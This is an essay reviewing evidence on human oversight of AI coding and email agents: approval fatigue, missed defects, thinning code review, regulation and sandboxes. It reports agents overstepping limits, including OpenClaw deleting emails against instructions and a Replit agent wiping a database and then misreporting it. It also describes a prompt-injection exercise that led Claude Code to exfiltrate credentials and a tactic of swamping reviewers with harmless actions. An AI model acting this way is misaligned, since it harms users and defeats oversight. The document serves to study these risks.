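No experiment has measured how many dangerous commands developers catch in their own projects. Researchers could measure this by slipping fake requests to approve dangerous commands into developers' normal work for several weeks, much as others slipped known cancers into a hospital's breast screening. The software would have to block any of these commands that a developer approved.

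Researchers would need to randomize when each planted prompt appears, so that developers who click through quickly didn't end up concentrated in the late group. They could also randomly show some developers the raw command and others a plain description of its effect, which would separate the effect of wording from that of rarity. They would also have to count refusals of harmless commands, because a developer who refuses every command will also refuse all the dangerous ones.

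The study would have to be large, but not impossibly so. If one prompt in 1,000 contained a planted command and each developer saw 100 prompts a day, 500 developers would see about 1,000 planted commands in 20 working days. They would have to consent in advance, which might make them more careful at first. Running the study for longer would show whether the extra care wore off. The result would be more convincing if it came from researchers who don't sell an agent.

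### Can asking more often reduce safety?

If reviewers catch fewer dangerous actions as prompts accumulate, each prompt about a harmless command makes them more likely to miss a later, dangerous one. Turan (2026) models this trade-off in *Oversight Has a Capacity*. No human reviewers took part, and Turan assumed the rate at which the modeled reviewer tires instead of estimating it from data.

In the model, a program gives each of 125 agent actions a risk score. Actions below a threshold run immediately, and the rest go to a reviewer. The reviewer stops every dangerous action until they have handled *C* requests, which is their capacity. After that, the chance that they stop a dangerous action falls with the number of requests, *n*:

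chance of stopping it = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × (*n* − *C*))

A reviewer with a capacity of 25 therefore stops 60% of dangerous actions by the 45th request, and only 20% from the 65th onwards. If the threshold is too low, harmless requests wear the reviewer out. If it is too high, dangerous actions run without anyone seeing them. The safest setting lies in between:

| Reviewer's capacity | Share of actions sent for review at the safest setting | Dangerous actions that get through at that setting | Dangerous actions that get through if the reviewer sees everything |
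|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

These results follow from the assumption that reviewers tire quickly, so they show how asking more often could reduce safety but don't establish that it does. The percentages mean little because Turan deliberately chose difficult cases, and about two-thirds of the 125 actions counted as dangerous.

An attacker could exploit a reviewer like this by hiding one malicious action among many harmless ones. In a simulation with a capacity of 25, the attack succeeded 40% of the time after 50 harmless actions when 88% of routine actions were sent for review. When only 26% were sent, the attack never succeeded until there were about 100 harmless actions.

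Anthropic's testers provide a rough check against real behaviour. They caught only 17% of dangerous commands at the start, whereas Turan's reviewer caught all of them. If the number of prompts caused the drop from 17% to 5%, a filter that kept sessions short would more than triple the share of dangerous commands people caught among those they saw. They would catch more overall than if they were asked about everything in a long session, as long as the filter still showed them more than about 30% of the dangerous commands (5 ÷ 17), which a fairly crude filter might do. But even with a perfect filter, people would still miss five in six dangerous commands unless something else about the prompts improved.

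### Watching an agent on manipulative websites

Many people supervise agents by watching them instead of approving each step. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested how well this works on websites with dark patterns, designs that steer people into choices against their interests, such as a pre-ticked box for sharing the user's data. Each of the 22 participants completed eight tasks alone and watched Operator, OpenAI's web-browsing agent, carry out eight others.

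Across the study's 16 designs, participants avoided the manipulation on average 72% of the time when alone and 85% of the time when supervising. They did better as supervisors on ten designs, equally well on four and worse on two.

The agent may deserve much of the credit for avoiding the manipulative designs. When Operator worked unsupervised, it avoided 11 of them and stopped to ask the user about the other five. On those five, supervisors avoided the manipulation only 54% of the time on average, compared with 33% without the agent. They did worst on a site that misleadingly presented registration as compulsory, where only a quarter avoided signing up. Each of these rates comes from only about 11 people.

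Supervisors often avoided a manipulation without noticing it, because they stopped the task when the agent did something unexpected, such as failing to scroll through the terms and conditions. They reported noticing manipulation in 34% of tasks, compared with 41% when they worked alone. Several looked at the product the agent had picked but not at the rest of the page.

Stopping the agent was also unusually easy, because participants watched a recorded video of Operator and could reject its actions by skipping ahead. Someone who stops a real agent may have to book the flight themselves, so they will probably put up with more odd behaviour before stepping in.

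### Confident reviewers who missed the defect

People can miss a problem even when they have time to investigate. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues asked 36 programmers to complete six short Python tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code passed the automatic checks but broke one of the written requirements. The researchers had warned participants in the instructions that these checks covered only basic functions.

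Participants fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

Most of them had made some effort to check. In one task, the agent wrote code to add up a customer's charges, but the code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Running the supplied example again wouldn't necessarily reveal this. Entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero. The failures break down as follows:

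| What went wrong | Cases |
|---|---|
| Relied on the automatic checks alone | 6 |
| Made only general checks, such as rerunning the example | 23 |
| Tested for a different problem | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but didn't recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but didn't fix it | 4 |

Four of the six tasks contained either a silent defect or an obvious one, so rarity wasn't the problem here. Time and skill seem to have mattered more. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed a silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't. The seven advanced programmers fixed 57% of the silent defects and the six beginners fixed 17%, though these groups are small. How often someone used AI agents made no detectable difference.

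An obvious failure may make people more careful, but perhaps only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a task in which the checks had visibly failed, but only one of 11 when they had completed one trouble-free task in between. Those 11 cases came from six people, so Dissanayake and colleagues treat the result as suggestive. Participants fixed 28% of silent defects in the first half of the study and 51% in the second, after they had seen how their earlier solutions had done. The feedback, practice or both may have helped.

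These were small exercises, and the share of participants who fixed the defect ranged from 8% to 75% depending on the task, so the overall 39% depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose. The study still shows that a person can work actively for several minutes and feel confident without checking what matters. Real developers take similar shortcuts. In an interview study that Wu and colleagues cite, some relied on passing tests as evidence that unfamiliar agent-written code was correct.

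### Does review of finished work catch what prompts miss?

Software companies traditionally have a second person review code before adding it to a product. The second reviewer could catch some of what a developer lets through while working with an agent, but agents produce much more code to review.

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of pull requests per engineer with the help of AI. The company got there in ten months, by which time it labelled about 90% of its pull requests as written by AI. Review changed a great deal over the study:

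| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by an automated reviewer | 19% | 84% |

The number of pull requests roughly tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The typical reviewer still commented on about three a month but approved twice as many without comment. If the shares and volumes cover the same months, pull requests with a human comment rose by about two-thirds, while those without one quadrupled.

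As with a yes to a permission prompt, a silent approval doesn't show whether the reviewer read anything.

The company found no obvious drop in quality. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature soon after an AI-written change. Perhaps the missing reviews had rarely caught important problems, or the automated reviewers caught those problems instead. He and colleagues conclude only that quality didn't suddenly collapse, because these measures miss many defects and outages, as well as code that becomes hard to maintain.

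Reviewers weren't obviously more lenient with AI-written code. He et al. compared changes by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. They found that after the doubling target, AI-written pull requests received about 9% more human comments and were just as likely to get a human review. However, Salerno et al. cite a study in which pull requests written with AI received fewer comments and reviews. At the company He et al. studied, the volume of code seems a better explanation for the decline in review than leniency.

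*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source AI research and development projects from 224 organisations on GitHub. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no sign of AI use. The rate for AI-written pull requests was typically about eight percentage points lower, but the gap disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor. People who run fleets of agents were already getting less review than others in early 2024, before coding agents were common. Their review rate was about 50% then and later fell below 30%.

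Some teams no longer have humans review code. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) quotes an instruction that the company StrongDM gives its agents: "Code must not be reviewed by humans." AI review doesn't necessarily make the work easier for people who still review code. In the same paper's survey, developers who used it didn't report less difficulty keeping up.

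Even a careful review can't catch harm that leaves no trace in the code, such as a leaked password. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people need to supervise agents while they work, because checking outputs misses some errors and others can't be undone.

Review is more useful when the agent has written something harmful into the program itself, such as code that skips a password check. If a permission prompt caught 14% of such changes and a later review caught 39% of the rest (the rate at which Dissanayake and colleagues' participants fixed silent defects), together they would catch just under half. That estimate is probably optimistic for a busy team, because a reviewer with twice the usual load is unlikely to spend 11 minutes on a short function. It also assumes that reviewers would spot deliberate sabotage as easily as an ordinary bug, although an attacker would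 try to hide the sabotage.

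## What human oversight do laws and deployment plans assume, and does it occur?

Plans for overseeing AI agents usually assume that a person will see what an agent is about to do, understand it and stop it if necessary. The European Union's AI Act will require such oversight for some systems, though not before December 2027, and the governments of Singapore and Australia recommend it for agents. Some of the documents note that people trust machines too readily or get tired of checking them. But oversight depends on several steps, any of which can fail. Rough figures for coding agents suggest that a person answering permission prompts might stop only about one dangerous action in ten.

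### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act's *Article 14* requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. High-risk uses include screening job applicants, but a coding agent doesn't fall into the category just because it can act on its own. The supplier must make it possible for the overseer to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies;
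- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a system's output automatically or too much;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

Article 14 lists what overseers must be able to do and sets no minimum for how many errors they must catch, whereas European rules on speed assistance set a minimum accuracy.

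Article 14 mentions automation bias but not fatigue, and it requires only that overseers be able to stay aware of the bias. Awareness may not help much. In Fleck and Mitroff's search experiment, participants still missed many rare targets when warned against answering "no" automatically. That error differs from automation bias, but it also came from habit.

The rules are stricter for systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. They presumably have to work separately because a second check helps most when the two people make different mistakes. The EU or a member state can waive the requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum if it considers two checks disproportionate.

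None of this applies yet. The high-risk rules were due to take effect on August 2, 2026, but nine days earlier the EU published an amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, that postponed them, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) reports. They now take effect on December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2, 2028 for those built into products. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) attributes the delay partly to difficulties with technical standards.

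Stand-alone systems already on the market by the new date will have to comply only if someone substantially modifies them afterwards, although those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A private company could therefore buy a recruitment tool in November 2027 and use it for years without Article 14 applying.

### Guidance written for agents

Singapore's guidance deals with agents directly and covers human weaknesses in much more detail. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from the country's media and technology regulator, IMDA, treats continuous human oversight of everything agents do as impractical at scale. It recommends asking for approval at "significant checkpoints" instead. These include permanently deleting data, sending messages, making payments and unusual behaviour, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median.

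The framework warns that people "remain susceptible to alert fatigue and automation bias". It recommends training overseers to recognise common failures, making sure they know the field they are supervising, and auditing their decisions. Organisations should track how often reviewers reject or change an agent's actions and how long they take, because few rejections or quick decisions may signal rubber-stamping. Both measures could reveal a problem, but they don't show whether reviewers are catching bad actions.

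IMDA also recommends denying an action by default when the approval process breaks down, for example when nobody can reach the supervisor. The Shanghai hospital did the opposite when a pharmacist didn't answer in time. IMDA's framework is guidance, so a company can adopt the checkpoints and leave out the audits.

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which American and other allied agencies helped write, says people should be able to watch and interrupt an agent as it works, approve its decisions, and audit and reverse its actions afterwards. Cybersecurity Dive quotes the guidance as advising organizations to require human approval "where the cost of error is high", such as before an agent resets a system or deletes critical records.

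The same guidance warns that agents can work faster than people can monitor them. Live monitoring is therefore a weak safeguard for an action that takes less than a second, and approval beforehand matters more. When the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) responded to an incident involving an agent in August, it again recommended that a person review, approve and monitor what agents do. It also advised individuals to use agents only for low-risk tasks that don't involve sensitive information, which would limit the harm if the person missed something.

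In the United States, NIST, the federal agency for technical standards, has yet to produce comparable guidance on agents. It is developing "overlays", which adapt its general catalogue of security controls to particular kinds of AI. As of October 2026, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* still listed those for single agents and groups of agents as proposals, and the only outline posted was for predictive AI. (NIST changed "AI" to "Super Intelligence" in the project's name that month to comply with an executive order.)

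NIST's *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) covers what companies and researchers told the government about agent security. Respondents widely agreed that agents pose new security threats, and they wanted guidance on implementation from the government, among other things. According to the Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agent Systems*, the submissions most often recommended giving agents as little access as possible, isolating them and controlling them as they run. They also favoured more human oversight when agents have more autonomy and the stakes are higher.

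### What developers plan for

Agent developers tend to describe when a person should take part and say less about how people behave over long periods of supervision. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, an August 2026 position paper, finds that documents from Salesforce and Amazon's cloud business discuss the person's role but not this behaviour. The paper describes Anthropic's plan as relying on the user's instructions at the start and on the agent to involve the user again later. Such a plan works only if the agent recognises when it should ask, which it may not do if it has misunderstood the task.

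Anthropic does discuss fatigue in its material on Claude Code, and its remedy is to have a model review most actions. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, even though its testers missed 86% of dangerous commands. The recommendation could make sense if people concentrate better when prompts are rare and they know the stakes are high, but Anthropic's experiment didn't test that.

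The Chinese technology company Tencent tries to reduce fatigue by letting users adjust when its coding agent, CodeBuddy, asks for approval. CodeBuddy reads files without asking but needs approval to edit them, run shell commands or use the network, according to a case study in IMDA's framework. Users can loosen the rules for a prototype and tighten them for a project with access to passwords or live systems. Approval to edit files lasts for one session, while approval for a shell command is permanent for that project or command. CodeBuddy can ask again if a later command looks suspicious, even when it matches an approved pattern.

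### The steps between a prompt and a refusal

A permission prompt prevents harm only if all of the following happen:

1. The safeguard is on.
2. The dangerous action triggers a prompt.
3. The person reads it.
4. The person understands what the action would do.
5. The person has the time and authority to refuse.
6. The refusal stops the action.

Users often switch safeguards off. For example, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in bypass mode. The consequences can be serious. One Cursor user turned off delete protection and later lost most of a project.

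Even with the safeguard on, a dangerous action may not trigger a prompt, because many users have created broad allow rules. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that attackers can exploit a stale "allow" decision when software checks an agent's permissions only once, at startup. In its hypothetical example, an attacker takes over a scheduling tool connected to a customer-support agent that has access to account records. The agent keeps relying on its old permissions, so the attacker can use it to reach functions that should require a new check each time. A developer's months-old allow rule creates a similar vulnerability.

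### The agent that was told to ask first

Summer Yue, who directs alignment research at Meta's superintelligence lab, found in February 2026 that an agent can also ignore an instruction to ask before acting. She was using OpenClaw, an open-source agent that manages email and calendars. According to TechBriefly's *OpenClaw AI agent ignores instructions wipes 200 emails for Meta director* (2026), she told it to suggest what to archive or delete in her inbox and added, "don't action until I tell you to". The agent had worked well for weeks on a test inbox, but once connected to her main inbox, it started deleting emails without asking.

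Ahmed (2026), in *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*, quotes Yue's post on X: "I couldn't stop it from my phone." She had to run to the computer the agent was on. TechBriefly puts the damage at more than 200 emails, while the AI Incident Database's *Summer Yue* entry says that the agent "attempted to delete" emails despite repeated commands to stop. All three accounts rely on Yue's own report.

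Yue called it a "rookie mistake". Her main inbox was much larger than the test one, and the agent seems to have lost her instruction to ask first during compaction, when an agent shortens its record of a long session to fit the model's limits. The instruction was only a sentence in that record. In Claude Code's Manual mode, by contrast, the program running the model holds back the command until the user answers, regardless of what remains in the record.

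Yan also concludes from the incident that software doesn't necessarily enforce instructions given in ordinary language. For higher-risk actions, IMDA recommends that organisations block an agent's access to a tool rather than tell the agent not to use it.

Yue's expertise couldn't help her because no request appeared for her to refuse. The agent's good record on the test inbox may also have made her more willing to trust it with the real one. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* defines automation bias as a tendency to over-trust a system that has performed reliably.

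### Reading, understanding and refusing

Even when a prompt appears, the user may not read it. Fewer than half of the developers in Salerno and colleagues' survey said they read permission requests carefully.

Users may not understand the requests they read, so CodeBuddy tries to help by explaining complex commands in plain language. In IMDA's example, a long command that begins with `mysqldump` comes with an explanation that it will make a compressed backup of the database, save it in a particular folder and leave the original unchanged. Someone who has never heard of `mysqldump` could use that explanation to make a reasonable decision.

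But the explanation has to be true, and IMDA cautions that a model's written reasoning may not faithfully explain its actions. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* cites research on agents that misrepresented what their tools had returned or hid their own failures. If the agent writes the explanation, an attacker who controls the agent may be able to describe a harmful command as a backup. A user who reads only the explanation would then be easier to fool than one who can read the command.

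Developers usually have the authority to refuse a command, but they also want the work done, sometimes by a tight deadline. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* points out that the same person has to both use the agent for their own goals and supervise it. Employees may also lack authority in practice, like the Washington Metro controller whose superintendent kept refusing his requests.

Designers sometimes rely on a human response that people rarely give. The designers of airliners' collision-avoidance system, for example, expected pilots to climb promptly, but pilots rarely do. Unlike pilots, who train for the task and have no reason to want a collision, a developer asked to approve commands has had no such training and has a reason to approve them.

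A refusal may also fail to stop the agent. Yue's commands from her phone didn't work, and some of the agents in Zhong and colleagues' reports got around limits on their tools. Article 14's requirement for a stop procedure addresses this problem, but a stop button is little use to someone who doesn't have the device it's on. The system also has to stop in a safe state, which may be hard to define for an agent halfway through moving a company's files.

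If nobody stops a harmful action, people may still be able to repair the damage if they know about it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* cites a 2025 *eWeek* report that an agent from the coding company Replit wiped a production database and then gave a false account of it. Someone who relies on the agent's account may therefore discover the loss too late or not know what to restore. Independent logs would help, but the Australian Signals Directorate warns that logs of agents' work can be so long and repetitive that the important entries are hard to find.

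### How the losses add up

Failures at different steps compound. Let *a* be the share of dangerous actions that happen in sessions with prompts on, *b* the share of those that trigger a prompt, *c* the share of prompted actions that the person refuses, and *d* the share of refusals that take effect. Then:

share of dangerous actions stopped = *a* × *b* × *c* × *d*

Suppose that 75% of sessions have prompts (*a* = 0.75) and that reviewers refuse 13.6% of the dangerous actions in those sessions (*c* = 0.136), as Anthropic's testers did. If every dangerous action in those sessions triggers a prompt and every refusal works, people stop 0.75 × 0.136, or about 10%, of dangerous actions. The table shows how the result changes with other assumptions.

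| Assumption | Dangerous actions stopped |
|---|---|
| 25% of sessions have no prompts and reviewers catch 13.6% | 10% |
| Allow rules also let a fifth of the remaining dangerous actions run | 8% |
| In addition, agents get around one refusal in ten | 7% |
| Every session has prompts, with no allow rules or workarounds | 14% |
| 25% of sessions have no prompts and reviewers catch twice as many | 20% |
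| 25% of sessions have no prompts and reviewers catch everything | 75% |

Restoring prompts to every session would raise the share of dangerous actions stopped only from 10% to 14%, while doubling reviewers' catch rate would raise it to 20%. A law that just required companies to keep prompts on would therefore achieve little. But even perfect reviewers can't stop more than 75% of dangerous actions if a quarter never reach them.

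The 10% is an illustration, because it combines figures from Claude Code users, who chose bypass mode while doing their own work, and paid testers, who missed the commands in an artificial environment. The fifth and the tenth in the table are invented, although allow rules certainly lower the result by some amount. At the 59.6% catch rate in Yan's study, people would stop about 45% of the commands.

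The calculation also assumes that dangerous actions are spread evenly across sessions. Developers may save bypass mode for projects where little can go wrong, which would make the result too low. Or they may use it for long tasks with many more actions, which would make the result too high. The calculation is meant for a design in which a person is the only reviewer, as in Claude Code's default until August 2026, but some of the other 75% of sessions probably ran in auto mode, where a model makes most of the decisions.

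### Green's case against oversight policies

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the researcher Ben Green surveyed 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms, and compared what they require of people with research on how people use algorithmic advice. He concluded that the policies rest on an untested assumption about what people can do, and that people are unable to provide the oversight expected of them.

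His second objection is that an oversight requirement can make things worse. If officials believe that a person will catch an algorithm's mistakes, they may adopt one they would otherwise have rejected. The requirement gives them a false sense of security and lets the agency and the vendor avoid responsibility when the algorithm causes harm.

Green proposed that an agency should have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public would review that justification before the agency could go ahead. Applied to agents, his test would require a company that relies on permission prompts to measure how many dangerous actions its reviewers catch. Article 14 comes closest to this by requiring that people can "effectively" oversee a system, but it doesn't specify how a company should show that they can.

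Green wrote about algorithms that mostly advise officials, such as those that estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime. Officials still make the decision when they ignore a risk score, but a developer who ignores a permission prompt leaves the decision to the agent. However, responding to a prompt may take a much simpler judgment than predicting whether a defendant will reoffend. If an agent asks to delete their entire inbox, most people can refuse without special expertise.

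### Does supervising agents make people worse at it?

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* argues that oversight weakens the abilities it depends on. It starts from an irony of automation that Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. The more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets and the less they know about the current situation, so they are least prepared when the machine fails and they have to take over.

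The paper argues that people overseeing agents have to follow a plan, the agent's choice of tools, and output that arrives faster than they can read it. They fall back on shortcuts, such as assuming that code is correct because it passes its tests. They also do less of the work themselves, so over time they get worse at recognising errors. Newcomers may never learn the work well enough to supervise it.

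The paper also describes how training could make the problem worse. Companies often use people's reactions to train and evaluate models. If tired users approve plans that sound confident and are easy to skim, and a company treats those approvals as signs of success, training may produce more such plans, which would make it even easier to approve without thinking. A model might also learn which mistakes its users rarely notice, and produce actions or explanations that hide them.

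This position paper draws on existing evidence and doesn't report a new experiment. Much of that evidence concerns chatbots. One study it cites found lower brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but that doesn't show they would be worse at spotting a dangerous command. The training loop is a reasonable prediction, but the paper describes it only as a potential loop.

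Studies of coding agents give mixed evidence on whether using automation makes people worse at overseeing it. In a survey by Salerno and colleagues, some developers admitted becoming less careful over time, but Dissanayake and colleagues detected no link between frequent use of agents and missed defects. Anthropic's testers also did badly from the start of their sessions. Poor oversight may therefore result more from the design of the task than from lasting damage to people's abilities.

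One of three objections the paper answers is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. It replies that agents are changing too fast for people to adjust, and that users have to authorise an agent's actions as they happen, whereas a search engine returns results for them to judge. But many users have adapted in one sense, by giving up approvals and watching the agent instead. This works better for catching misunderstandings than for stopping sudden harm.

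Another objection is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. According to the paper, they would help, but people rarely study explanations closely, and an explanation can make them trust a wrong answer more. Better tools also can't give people the rest or expertise they lack.

The last objection is that well-aligned agents won't need much supervision. The paper replies that nobody has yet shown that agents can be that reliable, and that training on users' preferences may reward the same agreeable outputs that discourage scrutiny. Even a very reliable agent would still need oversight, and overseeing it would be harder because people are more likely to miss a mistake when mistakes are rare. Whether that matters depends on whether the agent's errors decline faster than its reviewers' attention.

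### Oversight as a way to assign responsibility

Defenders of oversight requirements can reply that the requirements are meant to make someone answerable for what an agent does, as well as to catch errors. Ahmed reports that Kate Crawford, a researcher at the University of Southern California, uses the term "accountability laundering" for companies that blame an algorithm when something goes wrong. That excuse is harder to use if the company had to name a responsible person in advance. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency expects government bodies to do this for agents, and to keep records that trace outcomes to the agent's actions.

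An oversight requirement may also deter careless deployment. Reviewers cost money, so a company has to consider whether an agent is useful enough to justify them. A manager who is accountable for the agent's mistakes has reason to limit its access or delay its launch. These effects don't depend on anyone reading a prompt, so they could occur even with a 13.6% catch rate.

But the requirement could also, as Green feared, make a company feel safer about deploying a poor agent because it can point to a reviewer, particularly if the reviewer takes the blame. Which effect is stronger probably depends on who is liable when the reviewer misses something. If the company remains liable, it has a reason to find out whether its reviewers catch anything, but if the user becomes liable by pressing yes, the company has a reason to add more prompts.

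Holding someone responsible helps most when that person can change the system. According to IMDA's framework, staff at the accounting firm PwC in Singapore check the reports that a set of agents drafts, but a separate "use case owner" is accountable for ensuring appropriate oversight. If the staff stop reading the drafts, the owner has to fix that. The NTSB similarly attributed the 1996 Washington Metro collision to management rather than to the train's operator.

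## What keeps oversight working when people tire of prompts?

The remedies with the best evidence depend less on people paying attention. A sandbox, which limits what an agent can reach, cut Claude Code's permission prompts by 84%. An automated reviewer blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the test where people blocked 13.6%. Better-designed warnings require few resources and can change what people do, but people may still not understand the danger. None of these is enough alone. For example, a sandbox doesn't protect the files inside it, and the automated reviewer missed about one in six real cases of overreach.

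### Warnings that steer people towards safety

Akhawe and Felt found that Chrome users clicked through 70% of certificate warnings, and Google later redesigned the warning page. *Improving SSL Warnings* (Felt, Ainslie and colleagues, 2015) describes the new version, which had a short message in plain words and a bright blue button that led back to safety. The link for continuing to the site stayed hidden until the user clicked "Advanced".

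In the summer of 2014, Google randomly gave users of pre-release versions of Chrome one of four pages:

| Text | Layout | Warnings that users heeded |
|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 30.9% |
| New | Old | 32.1% |
| New | New, with a grey background | 58.3% |
| New | New, with a yellow background | 53.3% |

Nearly all of the difference came from the layout. After Google released the grey version to everyone, the share of warnings that users heeded rose from 37% to 62%, and it was still 61% about four months later. But most users saw at most one of these warnings a month, and a developer who sees a permission prompt every few minutes would have far more chance to get used to a new design.

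The new page did much less for people's understanding. In a separate survey, Felt and colleagues asked what might happen to someone who ignored the warning while checking email, and offered two answers: malware, or a hacker reading the email, which was correct. With the new text, 49% chose correctly, compared with 38% with Chrome's old text and the 50% expected from guessing.

People who follow a warning without understanding it will also follow it when it's wrong. Felt and colleagues couldn't tell which warnings came from real attacks, so they counted a user who turned back from a harmless site with a faulty certificate as a success. That user misses only one web page, but a permission prompt that pushed people towards "no" would be much more disruptive. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous and people refuse good and bad commands at the same rate, they will stop 999 harmless commands for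 every dangerous one. Pushing people towards "no" therefore makes more sense for a few prompts that are likely to matter, such as a request to delete a database.

### A limit on wasted alerts

Google also limits how often its static analysis tools, which look for mistakes in code without running it, may waste developers' time. Google's software engineering book, on the Abseil website, calls a reported issue an "effective false positive" if developers took no positive action after seeing it. This includes correct warnings about trivial matters, because developers treat them like false alarms. According to Reid, in *Lessons from building static analysis tools at Google*, fewer than 10% of the issues that a check raises during code review should be effective false positives, and a stricter class of checks is allowed none.

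Permission prompts far exceed the 10% limit on effective false positives. Users approve 97% of Claude Code's prompts, and all of those are effective false positives if approving a prompt counts as taking no action. A detector could meet the limit, but it would have to be extremely accurate. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous and the detector catches 90% of those, then to stay within the limit it could flag only about one in 10,000 harmless commands.

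Google's limit may be too strict for agents. A destroyed database does more harm than an ordinary bug, so preventing one could justify more false alarms. The measure is also flawed because it counts a correct warning against the tool when careless developers ignore it.

Before turning a feature on for everyone, designers can at least find out how many warnings people will see. Google (2025) did this with a Chrome setting that warns people before they open a site without a secure connection. In its experiment, the median user saw fewer than one warning a week, and 95% of users saw fewer than three.

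A few alerts may cause much of the burden in an existing system. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues, 2025) examined about 1,500 kinds of interrupting alert at the Mayo Clinic, excluding those for drug interactions and allergies. Eleven of them accounted for nearly half of all overrides. Staff overrode the most frequent alert 99% of the time. It warned doctors that nobody had verified a new patient's home medications, but it often appeared because a doctor had opened the record before the pharmacist finished verifying them.

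Some of the worst alerts were hard to remove, since four of the eight that were consistently frequent existed to satisfy regulations or documentation rules. Overrides of another alert, about isolating infectious patients, rose sharply around the time the clinic stopped requiring everyone to wear masks, although nobody had changed the alert during the study. Al Wahsh and colleagues attribute the problem to the change in mask rules, flaws in the alert's design, and cultural issues. A company that uses agents could make a similar list by counting how many prompts each command causes, and would need to repeat the count as its work changed.

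### Who should get the alert?

Alerts may also work better when they go to someone other than the person making the decision. *Medication safety alert fatigue may be reduced via interaction design* (Hussain, Reynolds and Zheng, 2019) reviewed 39 articles on how alert design affects whether prescribers accept advice. In the 22 studies that measured acceptance by checking patients' records for a changed prescription, prescribers accepted an average of 38.7% of alerts that interrupted them with a pop-up and 61.6% of those that reached them in other ways. The only alternative to pop-ups that appeared to help was sending the alert to a pharmacist, who could then advise the prescriber.

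Ranking alerts by risk and requiring a reason for an override showed no clear benefit across the studies, although the Shanghai hospital's doctors responded to warnings far more than to reminders. Written reasons may also be unreliable. An earlier study found evidence of monitoring in only 36% of cases where doctors overrode an alert by saying they would monitor the patient.

The evidence that pharmacists help is limited. Only seven of the 22 studies used an alternative to pop-ups, and four of those involved pharmacists. The alerts in those four covered areas such as antibiotics and doses for patients with kidney problems, where doctors may be more willing to take advice. But Hussain and colleagues plausibly suggest that pharmacists might help because they filter out irrelevant alerts and know how to raise a problem politely.

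*Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes a similar prototype for coding agents, built by an engineer at Nuro, a self-driving technology company. A small model approved the routine 90% of actions and sent anything sensitive to a person through Slack. The engineer abandoned the prototype when Anthropic released auto mode. A dedicated reviewer would have no deadline to meet on the task itself, but would also know less than the developer about what the agent was supposed to do.

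### Sandboxes

A sandbox limits what an agent can do even if nobody is watching. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) introduced one for Claude Code's shell commands. Inside it, a command can change files only in the project's folder and connect only to approved servers. The operating system enforces these limits, so they also apply to any program the command starts. When the agent needs something outside the sandbox, the user gets a prompt.

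The file and network limits depend on each other. Without the network limit, an agent could send a stolen password to an attacker, and it could escape that limit by altering the system if it were able to change any file.

The 84% reduction in prompts comes from Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*. For a developer who sees 100 prompts a day and spends five extra seconds reading each one, it would cut that extra reading time from about 35 hours a year to under six. If the sandbox removed only harmless prompts, the share that were dangerous would also rise, for example from one in 1,000 to one in 160. Dangerous prompts would still be rare enough for people to miss many of them, and the 84% figure doesn't measure how many accidents the sandbox prevented.

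A sandbox can also stop harm that the user has asked for by mistake. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt with a hidden request to send login details to an outside server. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 attempts. The instruction came from the user, so a reviewer that checked whether the user wanted the action would have had little reason to object, but a sandbox that limited network access would have blocked the transfer.

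The main drawback of sandboxes is that they interfere with legitimate work. In 41 of the 290 reports that Zhong and colleagues collected, the sandbox did not suit the task, for example because it blocked a test or let the agent delete files inside the project. Many tools respond to a blocked command by offering to run it again outside the sandbox. Repeated offers lead some users to turn the sandbox off, so approval fatigue can defeat this safeguard too.

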